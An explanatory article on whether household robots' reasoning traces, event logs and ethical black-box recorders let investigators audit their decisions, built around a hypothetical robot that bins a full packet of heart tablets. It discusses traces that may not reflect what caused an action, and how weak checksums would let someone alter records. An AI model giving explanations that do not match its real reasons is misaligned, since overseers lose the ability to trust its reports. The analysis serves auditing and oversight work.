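# Records of reasoning in household robots: what they store, what they disclose and whether they make decisions auditable

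## Household robots and the kinds of record they can keep

A household robot is a machine that senses its surroundings in a home and moves around or handles objects there with at least some independence from a human operator. Robot vacuum cleaners are the most familiar kind, and many now carry cameras. Since 2025 several companies have introduced humanoids, which have legs, arms and hands and are intended for laundry, dishes and tidying. Large AI models control many of these newer robots, and some of the models produce text or another readable intermediate step before the robot moves. A manufacturer can store that output together with camera images and motor data. The central question is whether such a record would let someone who was not in the room establish afterwards why the robot acted as it did.

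### Robots on sale, on order and on trial

DJI's ROMO, a robot vacuum that appeared in Europe in October 2025, cleans without human help and uses sensor technology from the company's drones (DroneXL, 2025). Such a vacuum can miss a corner or knock over a vase, but it cannot pick something up and throw it away. Humanoid robots can do this, and two Californian companies are aiming theirs at private homes, 1X Technologies with NEO and Figure with Figure 03.

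*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced 1X's NEO on 28 October at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, and promised deliveries in the United States in 2026 and elsewhere from 2027. Buyers booked a year's production, 10,000 robots, within five days, according to *NEO Factory* (2026), a 1X company page of 30 April. The page also reports full-scale production in Hayward, California, and says the robots then leaving the line were going first to 1X's own team for development and testing in homes. NEO was still on pre-order at the start of October 2026, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* from Market Business News. OODA Loop gave December as the planned delivery date and noted that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch. A litigator's article on Mondaq goes further than this evidence allows.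 It lists NEO in a group of robots, claims that many of them are already consumer products in use in homes, and puts NEO's autonomy at 60–70% without giving a source.

Figure presents Figure 03 as a robot for homes and commercial work but gives no price or sale date. The Mondaq article dates its first home trials to late 2025, and Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* lists it among the humanoids in mass production by September 2026. That month Figure published results for Helix 2.5, a version of the AI model that controls its robots. The robots worked in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that had not been used in training, where they had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed. They finished the whole task in 237 of 420 attempts, or about 56%, according to company figures reported by Dir.bg in *Figure отговори на критиките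 на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот*. Gulf News, in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, notes that no independent reviewer has checked these figures and that Helix 2.5 is a research milestone, not a product on sale. By the company's own count, 183 attempts failed, and in a private home someone might want any such failure explained.

### From a spoken request to a movement

Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* shows a humanoid robot tidying a living room by scooping toy blocks into a bin, tossing a pillow back onto the couch and switching off the television with the remote. When a person tells a humanoid to do this task, the robot goes through several steps between receiving the instruction and moving, which may run on different computers.

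Software first has to turn speech into a goal. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) describes a design in which a language model outside the robot picks the intended command out of the conversation. A second program, also outside the robot, converts the command into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. Only the vector reaches Redwood, the onboard model that controls NEO's body. 1X's factory page of April 2026 places perception, reasoning and decision-making on the robot's own computer, so this arrangement may have changed. If it still holds, the person's words and the language model's interpretation of them may be stored on a company server and the movement data in the robot.

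Redwood is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It combines the command vector with the images and with readings of each joint's position and the force on it. 1X also trained it to estimate where the robot's hands and the relevant objects appear in the image, which helps it cope with unfamiliar rooms.

Then the robot has to settle what to do and move its joints accordingly. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three neural networks, stacked by speed:

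- System 2 interprets the scene and the language and puts behaviours in order.
- System 1 turns System 2's goals and the sensor readings into target positions for all the joints, 200 times a second.
- System 0 turns those targets into commands for the individual actuators, 1,000 times a second, and keeps the robot balanced.

In one demonstration a robot spent four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher, a task that Figure breaks down into 61 actions. At the stated rates, the robot would have produced about 48,000 sets of joint targets and 240,000 sets of actuator commands in that time. A person could read a commentary on the 61 actions but would need software to interpret the commands.

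Figure's *Helix* describes the original version of the system, in which the slow network, System 2, updated its output seven to nine times a second. The fast network, System 1, issued between 22 and 29 sets of commands per update while reacting to new camera images of its own. System 2's output was a vector rather than text, so a designer who wants a readable account of the goal for a later inquiry has to make the system produce one in addition. 1X has described another approach for NEO, in which one model generates a video of how the scene should unfold and a second model works out the movements needed to produce that result.

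Some household robots can be operated remotely by a person who sees through their cameras. DroneXL reported that a human operator performed every task when the Wall Street Journal tried NEO around its launch. 1X's current product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as autonomous by default and offers a scheduled "Expert Mode" for chores it does not know. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the expert is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and can connect only after the owner has booked the session and admitted them by voice or phone. Light rings on the robot's head change colour while the expert is connected. Owners can also pilot the robot themselves from anywhere, using a phone and a headset. When the robot moves an object, it may therefore be controlled by a neural network, a company employee or a relative in another city. Because the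 rings signal an expert's connection only while it lasts, finding out the next day whether a person was in control requires a stored record.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, divides such systems into four layers: sensors and motors, the system software that connects them, the algorithms that perceive and plan, and the cloud services that deliver updates and collect data. Its central observation is that failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin. A smeared lens can lead a robot to mislabel an object and then grasp it wrongly, so an investigator with data from only one layer may mistake a symptom for the cause.

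### A packet of heart tablets

Suppose a robot tidying an older woman's living room throws away a full packet of heart tablets. She notices it is missing the next morning, when her dose is due. She had finished another packet of the same tablets that week and does not know whether the empty carton was still on the table. The robot's model writes a line of text before each action, and before this one it wrote, "The empty packet goes in the bin."

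That line belongs to the robot's reasoning trace, the text or other readable intermediate output that a model produces before or while the robot acts. The robot may also keep an event log, with time-stamped entries for sensor readings, commands, movements, errors and changes in who controls the robot. The log might show the gripper closing at 18:04:11 and opening over the bin nine seconds later. Sensor data, such as camera images and touch readings, take up far more space; Figure gave Figure 03 a fast wireless link so that its fleet can upload terabytes of this data. The reasoning trace, event log and sensor data together make up the record.

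The log and the trace deserve different degrees of trust. Ordinary software writes the log entries, and if the clock and sensors work, an entry that the gripper closed at a certain moment is good evidence that it did. The entry doesn't give a reason for the grasp. The trace appears to give one, but a neural network generated it, and its statement about the packet can be false. The trace can also be low in faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects the process that produced the action.

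An after-the-fact explanation is an interpretation of the record. Suppose the woman's daughter asks the robot the next day why it threw the tablets away, and it replies that the packet looked empty. A model composed that reply after the event, using the record or whatever part of it was available. The reply may be easier to follow than a log, but somebody would have to check it against the record, and it contains no new observation of what happened at 18:04.

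### Four questions and four causes

A robot is auditable if an outsider can establish from the record what it did, why, and who or what was responsible. Asking why involves two questions, so an auditor has four to answer.

The robot put a full packet in the bin at a certain time, with a certain movement. The event log and sensor data are the most direct evidence of what happened. They are also the core of the ethical black box, a proposed robot counterpart of the aircraft flight data recorder.

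A trace looks most useful for explaining why something happened, but that use also needs the most care. Feng and colleagues propose to measure a system's interpretability by how far its actions can be traced back to the images and instructions it received. This is stricter than requiring a plausible explanation, since a trace can mention an empty packet whether or not anything in the image led to the movement.

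Would the robot have left the carton on the table if it had been visibly full, or if the woman had said "leave my medicine alone"? An explanation that leaves such questions unanswered does not identify a cause, and the robot's owner will want the answers before letting it tidy again.

According to the Mondaq article, responsibility could fall on the hardware manufacturer, the developer of the AI model, the company that assembled the system, or the owner who gave an ambiguous command. A remote operator could also be responsible. Records can't settle responsibility by themselves, because it is partly a legal question, but a court would need the facts. For an injury case, the article points to the robot's decision logs, the sensor data from the time of the incident, and the exact version of the model then running.

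In the tablet case at least four causes fit the stored sentence equally well:

- (a) The model took the full packet for an empty one.
- (b) The model identified the empty packet correctly, but the arm took the other.
- (c) The sentence had no influence on the movement, and the robot bins any small carton.
- (d) A remote operator had control.

The four cases call for different remedies. Better perception would help with (a), and better control of the arm would help with (b). In (c), the maker would have to retrain the model and stop treating its sentences as reasons. In (d), investigators would look at a person and at whoever employs them or let them in.

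The easiest evidence to check is the log entry showing who was in control. If an operator was steering the robot at 18:04, the model's written reasoning doesn't explain what the arm did then. The model may have written it before the handover, or kept producing text while a person moved the arm. The entry needs exact start and end times, because an operator's session can begin or end in the middle of a chore, and it must distinguish a company expert from a family member with a headset.

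If the model had control, the camera frame from just before the grasp shows what was in view. If the frame covers the whole table and shows only one carton, (b) is very unlikely, because there was no empty packet for the model to identify. A full carton with its flap open and the leaflet sticking out would support (a). A reaching hand can block the head camera's view, so there may be no usable frame from the decisive moment. Figure 03 has a camera in each palm for such situations. The frame also shows a prescription label and whatever else lay on the table, so the investigator's interest in seeing it conflicts with the resident's privacy.

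A record of the gripper's path is most useful if it includes both the path the model commanded and the path the joints followed. If the commanded path led to the empty carton but the gripper went to the full one, that would point to (b). If both paths led to the full carton, (a) and (c) remain possible, as does a variant of (b) in which the mistake arose between the network that recognised the packet and the network that moved the arm. A stored estimate of where the model located "the empty packet" in the image could reveal that variant. Redwood computes estimates of this general kind, but it may not store them.

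To tell (a) from (c), an investigator has to rerun the software with changed inputs. The investigator first feeds in the stored images and instruction unaltered, to see whether the model again sends the arm to the full carton, and then changes one thing at a time. If a picture of a visibly full packet makes the model leave it alone, (a) is the better account. If the arm still goes for the carton after the sentence is replaced with "The full packet stays on the table", and also goes for a box of tea bags, the evidence favours (c). A rerun reproduces only what the software computed, so it would not reproduce a slip of the fingers.

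Repeating the decision also requires the same model the robot was running that evening, and household robots' models change. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO will gain abilities with every software update. The Mondaq article describes Figure 03 as learning in real time, in which case the model might have changed between the incident and the inquiry even without an update. Figure's own page mentions only that robots upload data for continuous learning, and in the 30-home trials the company used a fixed version of the system for each task. If robots in customers' homes also run fixed versions, an investigator can repeat the decision, provided that the maker logged the version number and kept a copy.

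## The flight recorder model: what an ethical black box stores

An inquiry into the missing tablets would depend on which entries the robot's manufacturer had chosen to keep. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed putting a standard recorder, the ethical black box, in every robot. Five years later their group published a draft specification that lists the recorder's fields in enough detail to write out what it would have stored about the tablets.

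### The case from aircraft and cars

Winfield and Jirotka argue that a continuous record of a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states is critical to finding out how and why it caused an accident. Accountability and responsibility depend on those findings, and the public is unlikely to trust robots without that transparency. Winfield told The Guardian that without an internal log, it will be "more or less impossible to tell what happened", a remark that also appears in Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”*.

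In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) apply the argument to the home. They imagine an older woman who falls in her flat while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders about. Her family would need the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong, and the manufacturer might not have the tools to find out. Winfield and colleagues expect such accidents to be more common than accidents with factory robots, which work in safety cages among trained staff, because homes are untidy and keep changing, and the people in them may be children or frail.

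Winfield wants the recorder to be compulsory "by law", as he wrote in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* Stanford HAI's *Should self driving cars and care bots all come black box recorders* covers a separate proposal by researchers who count on insurers, courts and customers to push companies into adopting black boxes.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) describes the precedents for an ethical black box in aircraft and road vehicles. Larger aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958. At first these stored the time, navigation data, the position of the aircraft's control surfaces and the pilots' control movements. Modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings such as the selected heading. Cars and lorries have event data recorders, for which the engineering body IEEE first published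 a standard in 2004. Both kinds of recorder timestamp their entries and overwrite the oldest ones when the memory is full. An aircraft recorder typically covers the last 17 to 25 hours, while a car's may cover as little as 30 seconds.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker when an investigator wants to know why the robot acted as it did. A flight recorder stores the selected heading that the autopilot steers by, so an investigator who reads it learns something about why the aircraft turned. A household robot's neural network has no setting for "treat this carton as empty" that a recorder could copy.

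Aviation also separates finding causes from assigning blame. Winfield and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that information from a major air accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to support punishment or legal claims. The robot recorder in the 2017 proposal, however, is also meant to help establish responsibility. A manufacturer that expects its robot's records to be used against it in court has a reason to store as few as the rules allow.

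### Three kinds of entry

The 2022 draft applies to social robots, meaning intelligent service robots designed to interact with people. A humanoid that tidies a living room on spoken request would fit that definition. The recorder can be a software module beside the robot's control system or a separate program connected over a network. It stores three kinds of entry, which the draft calls records:

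- One "meta data" entry identifies the robot and the recorder.
- One "data data" entry gives the number of stored operational entries, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the place in memory where the next will go.
- Many "robot data" entries describe the robot's operation and take up most of the memory.

The meta data entry must contain the robot's name, its manufacturer, the contact details of a responsible person, and the recorder's own name and version. The robot's version number, serial number and operator are optional. There is no field for the version of the AI model, which an investigator needs in order to rerun the decision about the tablets. The robot's version number, if the manufacturer fills it in, may describe only the hardware. In the draft's example, the version of a small humanoid called NAO is "4".

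Each robot data entry begins with its length and the date and time of writing. After that it can hold any of the following fields, among others:

| Label | Content |
|---|---|
| botT | Time on the robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's |
| actD, actV | Position commanded for a numbered actuator, and position it actually reached |
| tchS, irSe | Reading of a numbered touch or infrared sensor |
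| gyrV, accV | Rotation and acceleration |
| micI | Audio clip from a microphone |
| camF | Still image from a camera |
| txtC, txtR | Command to the robot as text, and the robot's reply |
| decC | Code for the robot's decision, with a reason |
| wifi | Connection status and signal strength |
| sysX | Anything the manufacturer chooses to define |
| chkS | Checksum of the whole entry |

The draft requires only two of these fields, the robot's clock time and the checksum. The rest are presumably optional because robots differ, and a wheeled toy has no use for some of the fields that a humanoid needs. But a manufacturer could therefore record only the two required fields, storing no images or decisions, and still claim to follow the standard.

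The draft suggests different recording rates for different kinds of information. The recorder might store motor positions and short-range sensor readings once every 2 seconds, and a camera image once every 10 seconds or less often. It logs the user's commands and the robot's replies whenever they occur. A manufacturer may change these defaults.

When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites its robot data entries, starting with the first, so it always holds the most recent stretch of operation. The length of that stretch depends on the size of the memory, and the draft sets no minimum. Its sample recorder contains 400 entries. At the default rates, a recorder writes six entries every ten seconds, five for motors and sensors and one for the camera, so 400 entries cover about eleven minutes. If the robot kept tidying, the entries from 18:04 would be gone by about 18:15.

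The woman discovers her loss only the next morning. A recorder that ran all night would need room for about 30,000 entries to keep the evidence until eight o'clock, or fewer if it paused while the robot charged. An aircraft recorder covers a long enough period for this, but a car recorder covers far too little. A crash could trigger a recorder to save its contents, but a packet dropping into a bin gives the robot no such signal.

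### What the checksum protects

A checksum is a short number that the recorder computes from all the characters in an entry and stores with it. Someone who reads the entry later repeats the calculation. If a memory fault has changed a digit, the two results will almost certainly differ, and the reader will know not to trust the entry.

Winfield and colleagues specify a non-cryptographic hash function for each entry's checksum, with the exact function still to be chosen. Such functions are fast and good at catching accidental damage, but they do not protect against deliberate changes, because the calculation involves no secret. An employee who replaced "The empty packet goes in the bin" with an empty reason could run the same function on the new text and store the matching number. The employee could also delete a whole entry and correct the count of entries. Every other checksum would still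 be correct, since each one covers a single entry. A tamper-evident record needs cryptographic protection, which the draft leaves out.

The draft is also inconsistent about the checksum's length. Its general layout allows four characters, its lists of fields allow eight hexadecimal digits, and a full 64-bit hash needs sixteen. The same reading software might therefore be unable to check recorders built by two programmers who both followed the draft.

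### The field for the decision

The decC entry comes closest to recording a reason. It consists of a four-character code for the robot's next action, such as turning left or speaking an alert, followed by a reason in free text. The manufacturer or operator decides which code stands for which action. If there is no reason, the recorder stores an empty string.

The draft's example comes from a simple wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. The field reads "0020:obstacle detected", and a comment beside it explains that the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. Without the comment, a reader couldn't tell from this field which way the robot was turning or which side the obstacle was on. An earlier prototype, which Winfield presented in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), used the number 2 for turning left. An outsider therefore needs the list of codes for that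 robot and software version, but the draft doesn't require the manufacturer to store it or hand it over.

For such a simple robot, the reason can still be good evidence. The same entry contains the infrared readings, and two of the eight stand out from the rest, which fits an obstacle on one side. If the robot runs on hand-written rules, the programmer can also attach the words "obstacle detected" to the rule that triggers the turn, so that the text and the movement have the same cause.

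A vision-language-action model has no rule that a programmer could attach the words to. The manufacturer could put the model's reasoning trace in the field, which allows entries of up to 99,999,999 characters. But the recorder would store the sentence about the empty packet in the same way whether or not it influenced the arm. If the model passes only a vector from one network to the next, the manufacturer may have no text to store, and the draft allows an empty reason.

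### The tablets as recorder entries

Suppose the robot that threw away the tablets carried such a recorder, and that its manufacturer used the optional fields and the default timings. Actuator 019 is the gripper, and its value is the distance between the fingers in millimetres. In the manufacturer's list, code 0112 means "put object in bin". Without the other joints, the clock times and the checksums, the entries might look like this:

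| Written at | Content |
|---|---|
| 18:03:40:200 | txtC Tidy the living room |
| 18:04:05:000 | camF 01: image from the head camera |
| 18:04:10:500 | actD 019:+0090.00, actV 019:+0090.00, decC 0112:The empty packet goes in the bin |
| 18:04:12:500 | actD 019:+0020.00, actV 019:+0024.00 |
| 18:04:14:500 | actD 019:+0020.00, actV 019:+0024.00 |
| 18:04:15:000 | camF 01: image from the head camera |
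| 18:04:16:500 | actD 019:+0020.00, actV 019:+0024.00 |
| 18:04:18:500 | actD 019:+0020.00, actV 019:+0024.00 |
| 18:04:20:500 | actD 019:+0090.00, actV 019:+0090.00 |

These lines help establish what the robot held and for how long. The control system commanded the fingers to close to 20 millimetres, but they stopped at 24, so there was probably something about 24 millimetres thick between them. They held it for at least six seconds and had let go by 18:04:20.5. The woman could measure another carton of the same tablets to check whether it is about that thick.

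She could not tell from the measurement whether the carton was full, because an empty carton is the same size as a full one unless somebody has crushed it. The weight might show this, and some household robots measure the force on each joint, but the draft has no field for force. It also has no field for the robot's position in the room, which Winfield and colleagues included in their 2020 list of what a recorder should hold. The joint angles show how the robot held its arm, but an investigator would also need to know where the robot stood to be sure that the arm was over the bin. The manufacturer could choose to store both force and position in the sysX field.

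The gripper closed at 18:04:11, between two entries. The first shows the hand open and the second shows it already holding something. The table would look the same if the fingers had first closed on the empty carton, lost it, and closed on the full one a second later. An investigator who wanted to know whether the robot had meant to take the other packet would have only one point on the arm's path before the grasp and one after it.

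Robots produce far more data than that. At the rate Figure gives for its Helix 02 system, the network that sets joint positions would issue 400 sets of targets in the two seconds between entries. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) describes a research robot with an arm and a multi-fingered hand on a wheeled base. Its arm interface runs at 1,000 cycles a second and its hand interface at 333. The robot collects data for training, so its designers have other reasons to want detail, but a two-second interval is still very coarse for a hand. It better suits the slow wheeled robots in the draft's examples.

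The camera images have a similar gap. One was taken six seconds before the grasp, when the camera may still have been pointed at the sofa, and the other four seconds after it, when the packet had left the table. The images may not show whether an empty carton lay beside the full one. A manufacturer could close both gaps while still following the draft, by writing entries more often or by saving an image whenever the gripper starts to close.

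The draft has no field for who was in control. If a remote operator had steered the arm, the commanded and actual positions could look the same as they do in the table. The "operator" in the meta data entry doesn't identify who was in control either, because the draft's example for it is an organisation, Bristol Robotics Lab, and the field doesn't change when a person with a headset takes over. The wifi field shows only that the robot was online, which it may be all day.

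The omission is odd because the group had already considered something similar. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) expected a recorder to log internal states such as "operation mode". The list published two years later had no such field, though a manufacturer could again use sysX. If a company employee can operate a household robot from another country, a required field for the start and end of every remote session would probably help an inquiry more than any other single addition.

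### A robot that consults its own recorder

In the draft, data flow only from the robot's control system to the recorder, which must not affect the robot's operation. A fault in the recorder therefore can't cause an accident, and investigators don't have to ask whether the robot behaved differently because of something it read from the recorder.

Winfield and colleagues also list the benefits of a standard recorder, including that a robot could use it to answer the question "Why did you just do that?" They concede in a footnote that this would violate the principle that the recorder is passive, because the robot's control system would have to read its own recorder to answer.

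A separate program, perhaps on the owner's phone, could read a copy of the entries and compose the answer without sending anything back to the robot's control system. This would keep the one-way rule, but in the tablet case the program could do little more than rephrase the sentence in the decision field. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues consider a household robot that gives an account of itself from its data recorder. They advise investigators not to take the account at face value and ask whether it would be neutral. Their co-authors include Winfield and Jirotka, who proposed the recorder.

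### After the first draft

Winfield presented the draft in May 2022 as a request for comments, the format engineers used for early internet standards. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), he called it incomplete because it covered only the data and their format, and he promised further versions. RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft, includes none in its list of *publications and useful links*, which runs to 2025. The public specification therefore still seems to be version 0.1, though the group may have continued the work without publishing it.

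Members of the RoboTIPS project presented the standard to robotics experts and policy makers at a roundtable with a British parliamentary group, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The Open Standard on the Ethical Black Box for robots*. They also staged mock accidents with a care robot and a toy dog. In March 2025, RoboTIPS announced that it was a finalist for a research award.

A World Economic Forum article (2022) described the aim as a recorder that would become standard in robots of all makes and applications. That has not happened, and no robot sold for the home appears to carry an ethical black box, though a manufacturer could have built in something similar without advertising it.

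Many robots produce logs for the companies that make them. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) examines the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Within seconds of starting up, the robot opened connections to two remote servers and kept them open while it ran. Messages intercepted before the robot encrypted them included one from 9 September 2025 labelled "reportState". Such messages might help to reconstruct an incident, but they go to a distant server, not to a recorder that an investigator could take out of the robot.

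Engineers who build humanoids want much fuller logs for their own use. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes the records its developers would like to have after a failed run. These would include sensor recordings, ideally lossless, along with the state of the robot's behaviour software, the controller's variables and the position of the body over time. The developers also want software that lets them drag a slider through the run and see the robot and its surroundings in three dimensions. Such a log would show the fingers closing on the carton, and if it included the state of the control software, it might also show who was controlling the robot. But it would be a debugging tool for developers, and the woman whose tablets are missing would have to ask the company for it.

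## What different robot designs produce that could be recorded as reasoning

A recorder may have a field for the robot's reason, but a manufacturer can fill it only if the robot's software produces something to put there. Some robots carry out named steps that programmers have defined. Others use neural networks that turn camera images directly into movements. Designs that produce a sentence such as "The empty packet goes in the bin" would do so in different ways, and some designs would not produce one at all.

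### Plans that a program carries out

In a robot with an explicit symbolic plan, each action has a name, such as grasping or inserting, and slots for the object, the arm and settings such as grip type. Software arranges these actions into a plan and executes them in turn. *RobAuditor* (Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the University of Bremen and its partners that builds an audit trail from these steps.

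While the robot works, its control program sends RobAuditor an entry for each action, with the object, the arm and the start time. RobAuditor links the entries to the sensor and motor readings from the same period and stores everything as an episode, a tree in which each task branches into smaller actions. Someone can later look up, for example, what the camera showed just after the robot put a canister into a tray. RobAuditor also summarizes what the robot did, when, with which objects, how it went and why, in a PDF for people and a JSON file for software.

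In the tablet case, the episode might contain a grasping action on "packet 2" with the right arm, as part of clearing the table. The same program ordered and reported this step, so the packet in the record would match the one in the plan. An investigator could look up the rule that sends empty packets to the bin. But the program would have got the label "empty" from image-recognition software, and the episode would contain the label but not the image features that led to it.

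RobAuditor stores more than the steps the program executed. It can simulate the robot and its surroundings to refine the reported entries, so an investigator would have to know which details came from the robot and which from the simulation.

It also judges whether actions succeeded, but its calculation can give misleading results. Checking programs give each action a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. For a task made up of several smaller actions, the published algorithm multiplies together the confidence of each success and one minus the confidence of each failure. The task counts as a success if the product is above 0.5. Three successes at a confidence of 0.8 give 0.51, so the task succeeds, but four give 0.41, and the algorithm returns a failure with a confidence of 0.59. It then attaches only the explanations that agree with the final verdict, and here there are none. A long chore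 in which every step went well could therefore be recorded in the audit trail as an unexplained failure.

Kenghagho and colleagues demonstrated RobAuditor on robots for sterility testing in medical laboratories. In one trial, a person unexpectedly moved a canister and the robot failed to grasp it. The system reported the failure and generated a recovery plan. A living room contains many more kinds of object than a sterility test involves, and somebody would have to describe them and the chores in advance.

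### A language model that gives the orders

A robot that has learned its movements from data has no list of named steps to report, but its maker can add a language model that breaks each chore into short written commands for a separate movement model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system of this type. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planning model looks up the travel itinerary and the weather forecast, selects suitable clothes, and issues commands such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". It also monitors the result to determine when to issue the next command.

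A record of this system could hold every command, every lookup and every judgement that a step was complete, which is enough to sort many failures by cause. Google DeepMind tried the system on eight long tasks with two-armed laboratory robots and reported a total failure rate of 22%. The planner made a wrong plan or gave a wrong command in 9%, the system ended a step too early or too late in 4%, and the movement model failed to complete its step in another 9%. The record would show a wrong command, but when the movement model failed, the commands might all be correct and would not explain what the arm did.

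The command "put the empty packet in the bin" also does not specify which carton the planner meant. Google DeepMind's planner can output the coordinates of an object in the camera image, and sometimes does so while reasoning. If the record included the coordinates for "the empty packet", an investigator could see whether the planner had chosen the wrong carton or the error arose later, in the movement model or the hand.

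Newer versions keep this division of labour. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner that can direct a task for several minutes, through hundreds of decisions. The planner's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists text as the only output, up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). Clubic's *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics ER‑2, son IA qui fait collaborer plusieurs robots* explains that engineers register the movement model as a tool for the planner to call. Each call is a natural place to log the command, because it passes from one program to another.

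Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November 2026. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, the planner tracked the workflow while the 2.5 movement model controlled a humanoid's arms and hands, according to IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型*. The system runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. A household robot built this way might therefore keep no copy of the text.

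### Models that write before they move

Some VLAs write text themselves before they output movements. Researchers call this an embodied chain-of-thought, after the step-by-step reasoning that language models produce before an answer. There is no standard format. Ganai, Luo and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, work with a format of up to seven fields for a robot arm. With invented contents for the tablet case, it might look like this:

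| Field | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Plan | Pick up the toys, clear the table, straighten the cushions |
| Visible objects | Mug, newspaper, reading glasses, packet |
| Subtask | Put the empty packet in the bin |
| Subtask explanation | The packet is empty, so it is rubbish |
| Move | Move down and to the left |
| Move explanation | The packet is below the gripper, on its left |
| Gripper position | 212, 148 |

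An investigator would find the list of objects especially useful. It includes one packet, so if the camera image shows two, the model left one out. Unlike a command alone, the explanation of the subtask explicitly gives a reason.

Google DeepMind's format is more compact. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reproduces the trace of a humanoid packing objects into a white bag. One entry gives the next step, "pick up the yellow tennis ball from the table with your left hand", and describes the motion, "left arm moves forward". Once the hand has the ball, the next step changes to putting it in the bag. When a water bottle slips out of the right hand and lands near the left, the next entry assigns the bottle to the left hand. A reader can follow the change of plan, but the entry has no field for a reason. In a trace like this, the word "empty" would be the only clue to why the packet went in the bin.

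The 2025 report appears to be the most detailed public account of these traces. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents the latest version as the most capable VLA in the line. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, says the robots "think and then interact" but doesn't specify whether the thinking is text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* claimed that the preceding version can explain its approach while acting. That explanation could be a reply to the user, generated separately from whatever the model produced before it moved.

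IT之家 reports that version 2.5 also has a safety mechanism that steers the robot away from physical hazards as it works. An intervention by this mechanism could make a movement differ from the written step, and the record would need an entry for each intervention to show why.

### How a model learns to write a trace

VLAs learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task correctly. Most demonstrations come with a single instruction and no reasoning, so developers have to add it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave videos of demonstrations and their instructions to Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. Gemini divided each video into steps, wrote one sentence for each step, and marked where the step ended. The researchers checked the results by hand, then put the sentences into a format that lists the whole plan, what the robot has done so far,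 and what it needs to do now.

Next they trained a VLA on the annotated demonstrations, with a loss, a measure of error that training reduces, made up of two parts:

L = λ₁ · L_reason + λ₂ · L_act

The first part, L_reason, is large when the model gives a low probability to the annotator's sentence, given the camera image, the previous sentence and the instruction. L_act is large when the model gives a low probability to the demonstrated movements, given the images, the current sentence and the instruction. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ add up to one. The model learns to imitate the annotator's text and the demonstrator's movements. As Wu and colleagues point out, neither part of the loss measures whether a movement achieves what the sentence describes. Finding out whether the sentence influences the movement at all requires separate tests.

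Gemini wrote the explanations in the training text after watching the whole demonstration, without access to the reasons of whoever or whatever controlled the robot. A VLA trained on such text learns to produce what an observer would plausibly write about the scene. The sentence about the empty packet may be what an annotator would have written after seeing a carton move towards a bin.

Ganai and colleagues go further and use the correct action to choose the training text. They first have other AI models fill in the fields and randomly leave some out, to obtain traces of varying length. They train a single model on these in two roles. In one role it sees the scene and the task, C, and has to write a trace, Z, and then the action, A. In the other it sees the correct action as well and writes a trace to fit. For each demonstration they draw several traces from the second role and give each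 a weight:

w = p(Z, A | C) / q(Z | C, A)

Each trace's weight is a ratio. The numerator is the probability that the model, without having seen the action, would write the trace and then act correctly. The denominator is the probability that it would write the trace when already given the action. A trace gets a high weight if it helps predict the right action, and a low one if it is merely easy to write in hindsight. The researchers randomly pick one trace per demonstration, with probability proportional to its weight, and train the final model on the chosen traces.

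A simulated robot arm succeeded at more tasks with the selected traces than with the full seven fields, and the selected traces were about half as long. The selection favoured short statements of the subtask and the move over the fields that explained them, because the explanations did little to help predict the action. The list of visible objects remained in only about 20% of the traces. Someone investigating the tablets would most want the explanations and the object list. The mix of fields was different for a real arm, notably in these same fields, so the result may not carry over to a household robot. Still, a manufacturer that trains only for performance has no reason to keep a field because an investigator might need it.

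### Models that go straight to the movement

A plain VLA computes which movements are probable and outputs one of them, without producing any text. Its training rewards it only for matching the demonstrated movements. The record can hold only its inputs and outputs, so an investigator looking for a reason would have to rerun the model.

The same network can produce a reasoning trace or none, depending on whether its thinking mode is on. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* compares its VLA with the mode on and off, and finds that the robots get considerably further in multi-step tasks when it is on. A manufacturer may still switch it off for simple chores. The event log should therefore record the setting, or an investigator could think a trace was deleted when it was never produced.

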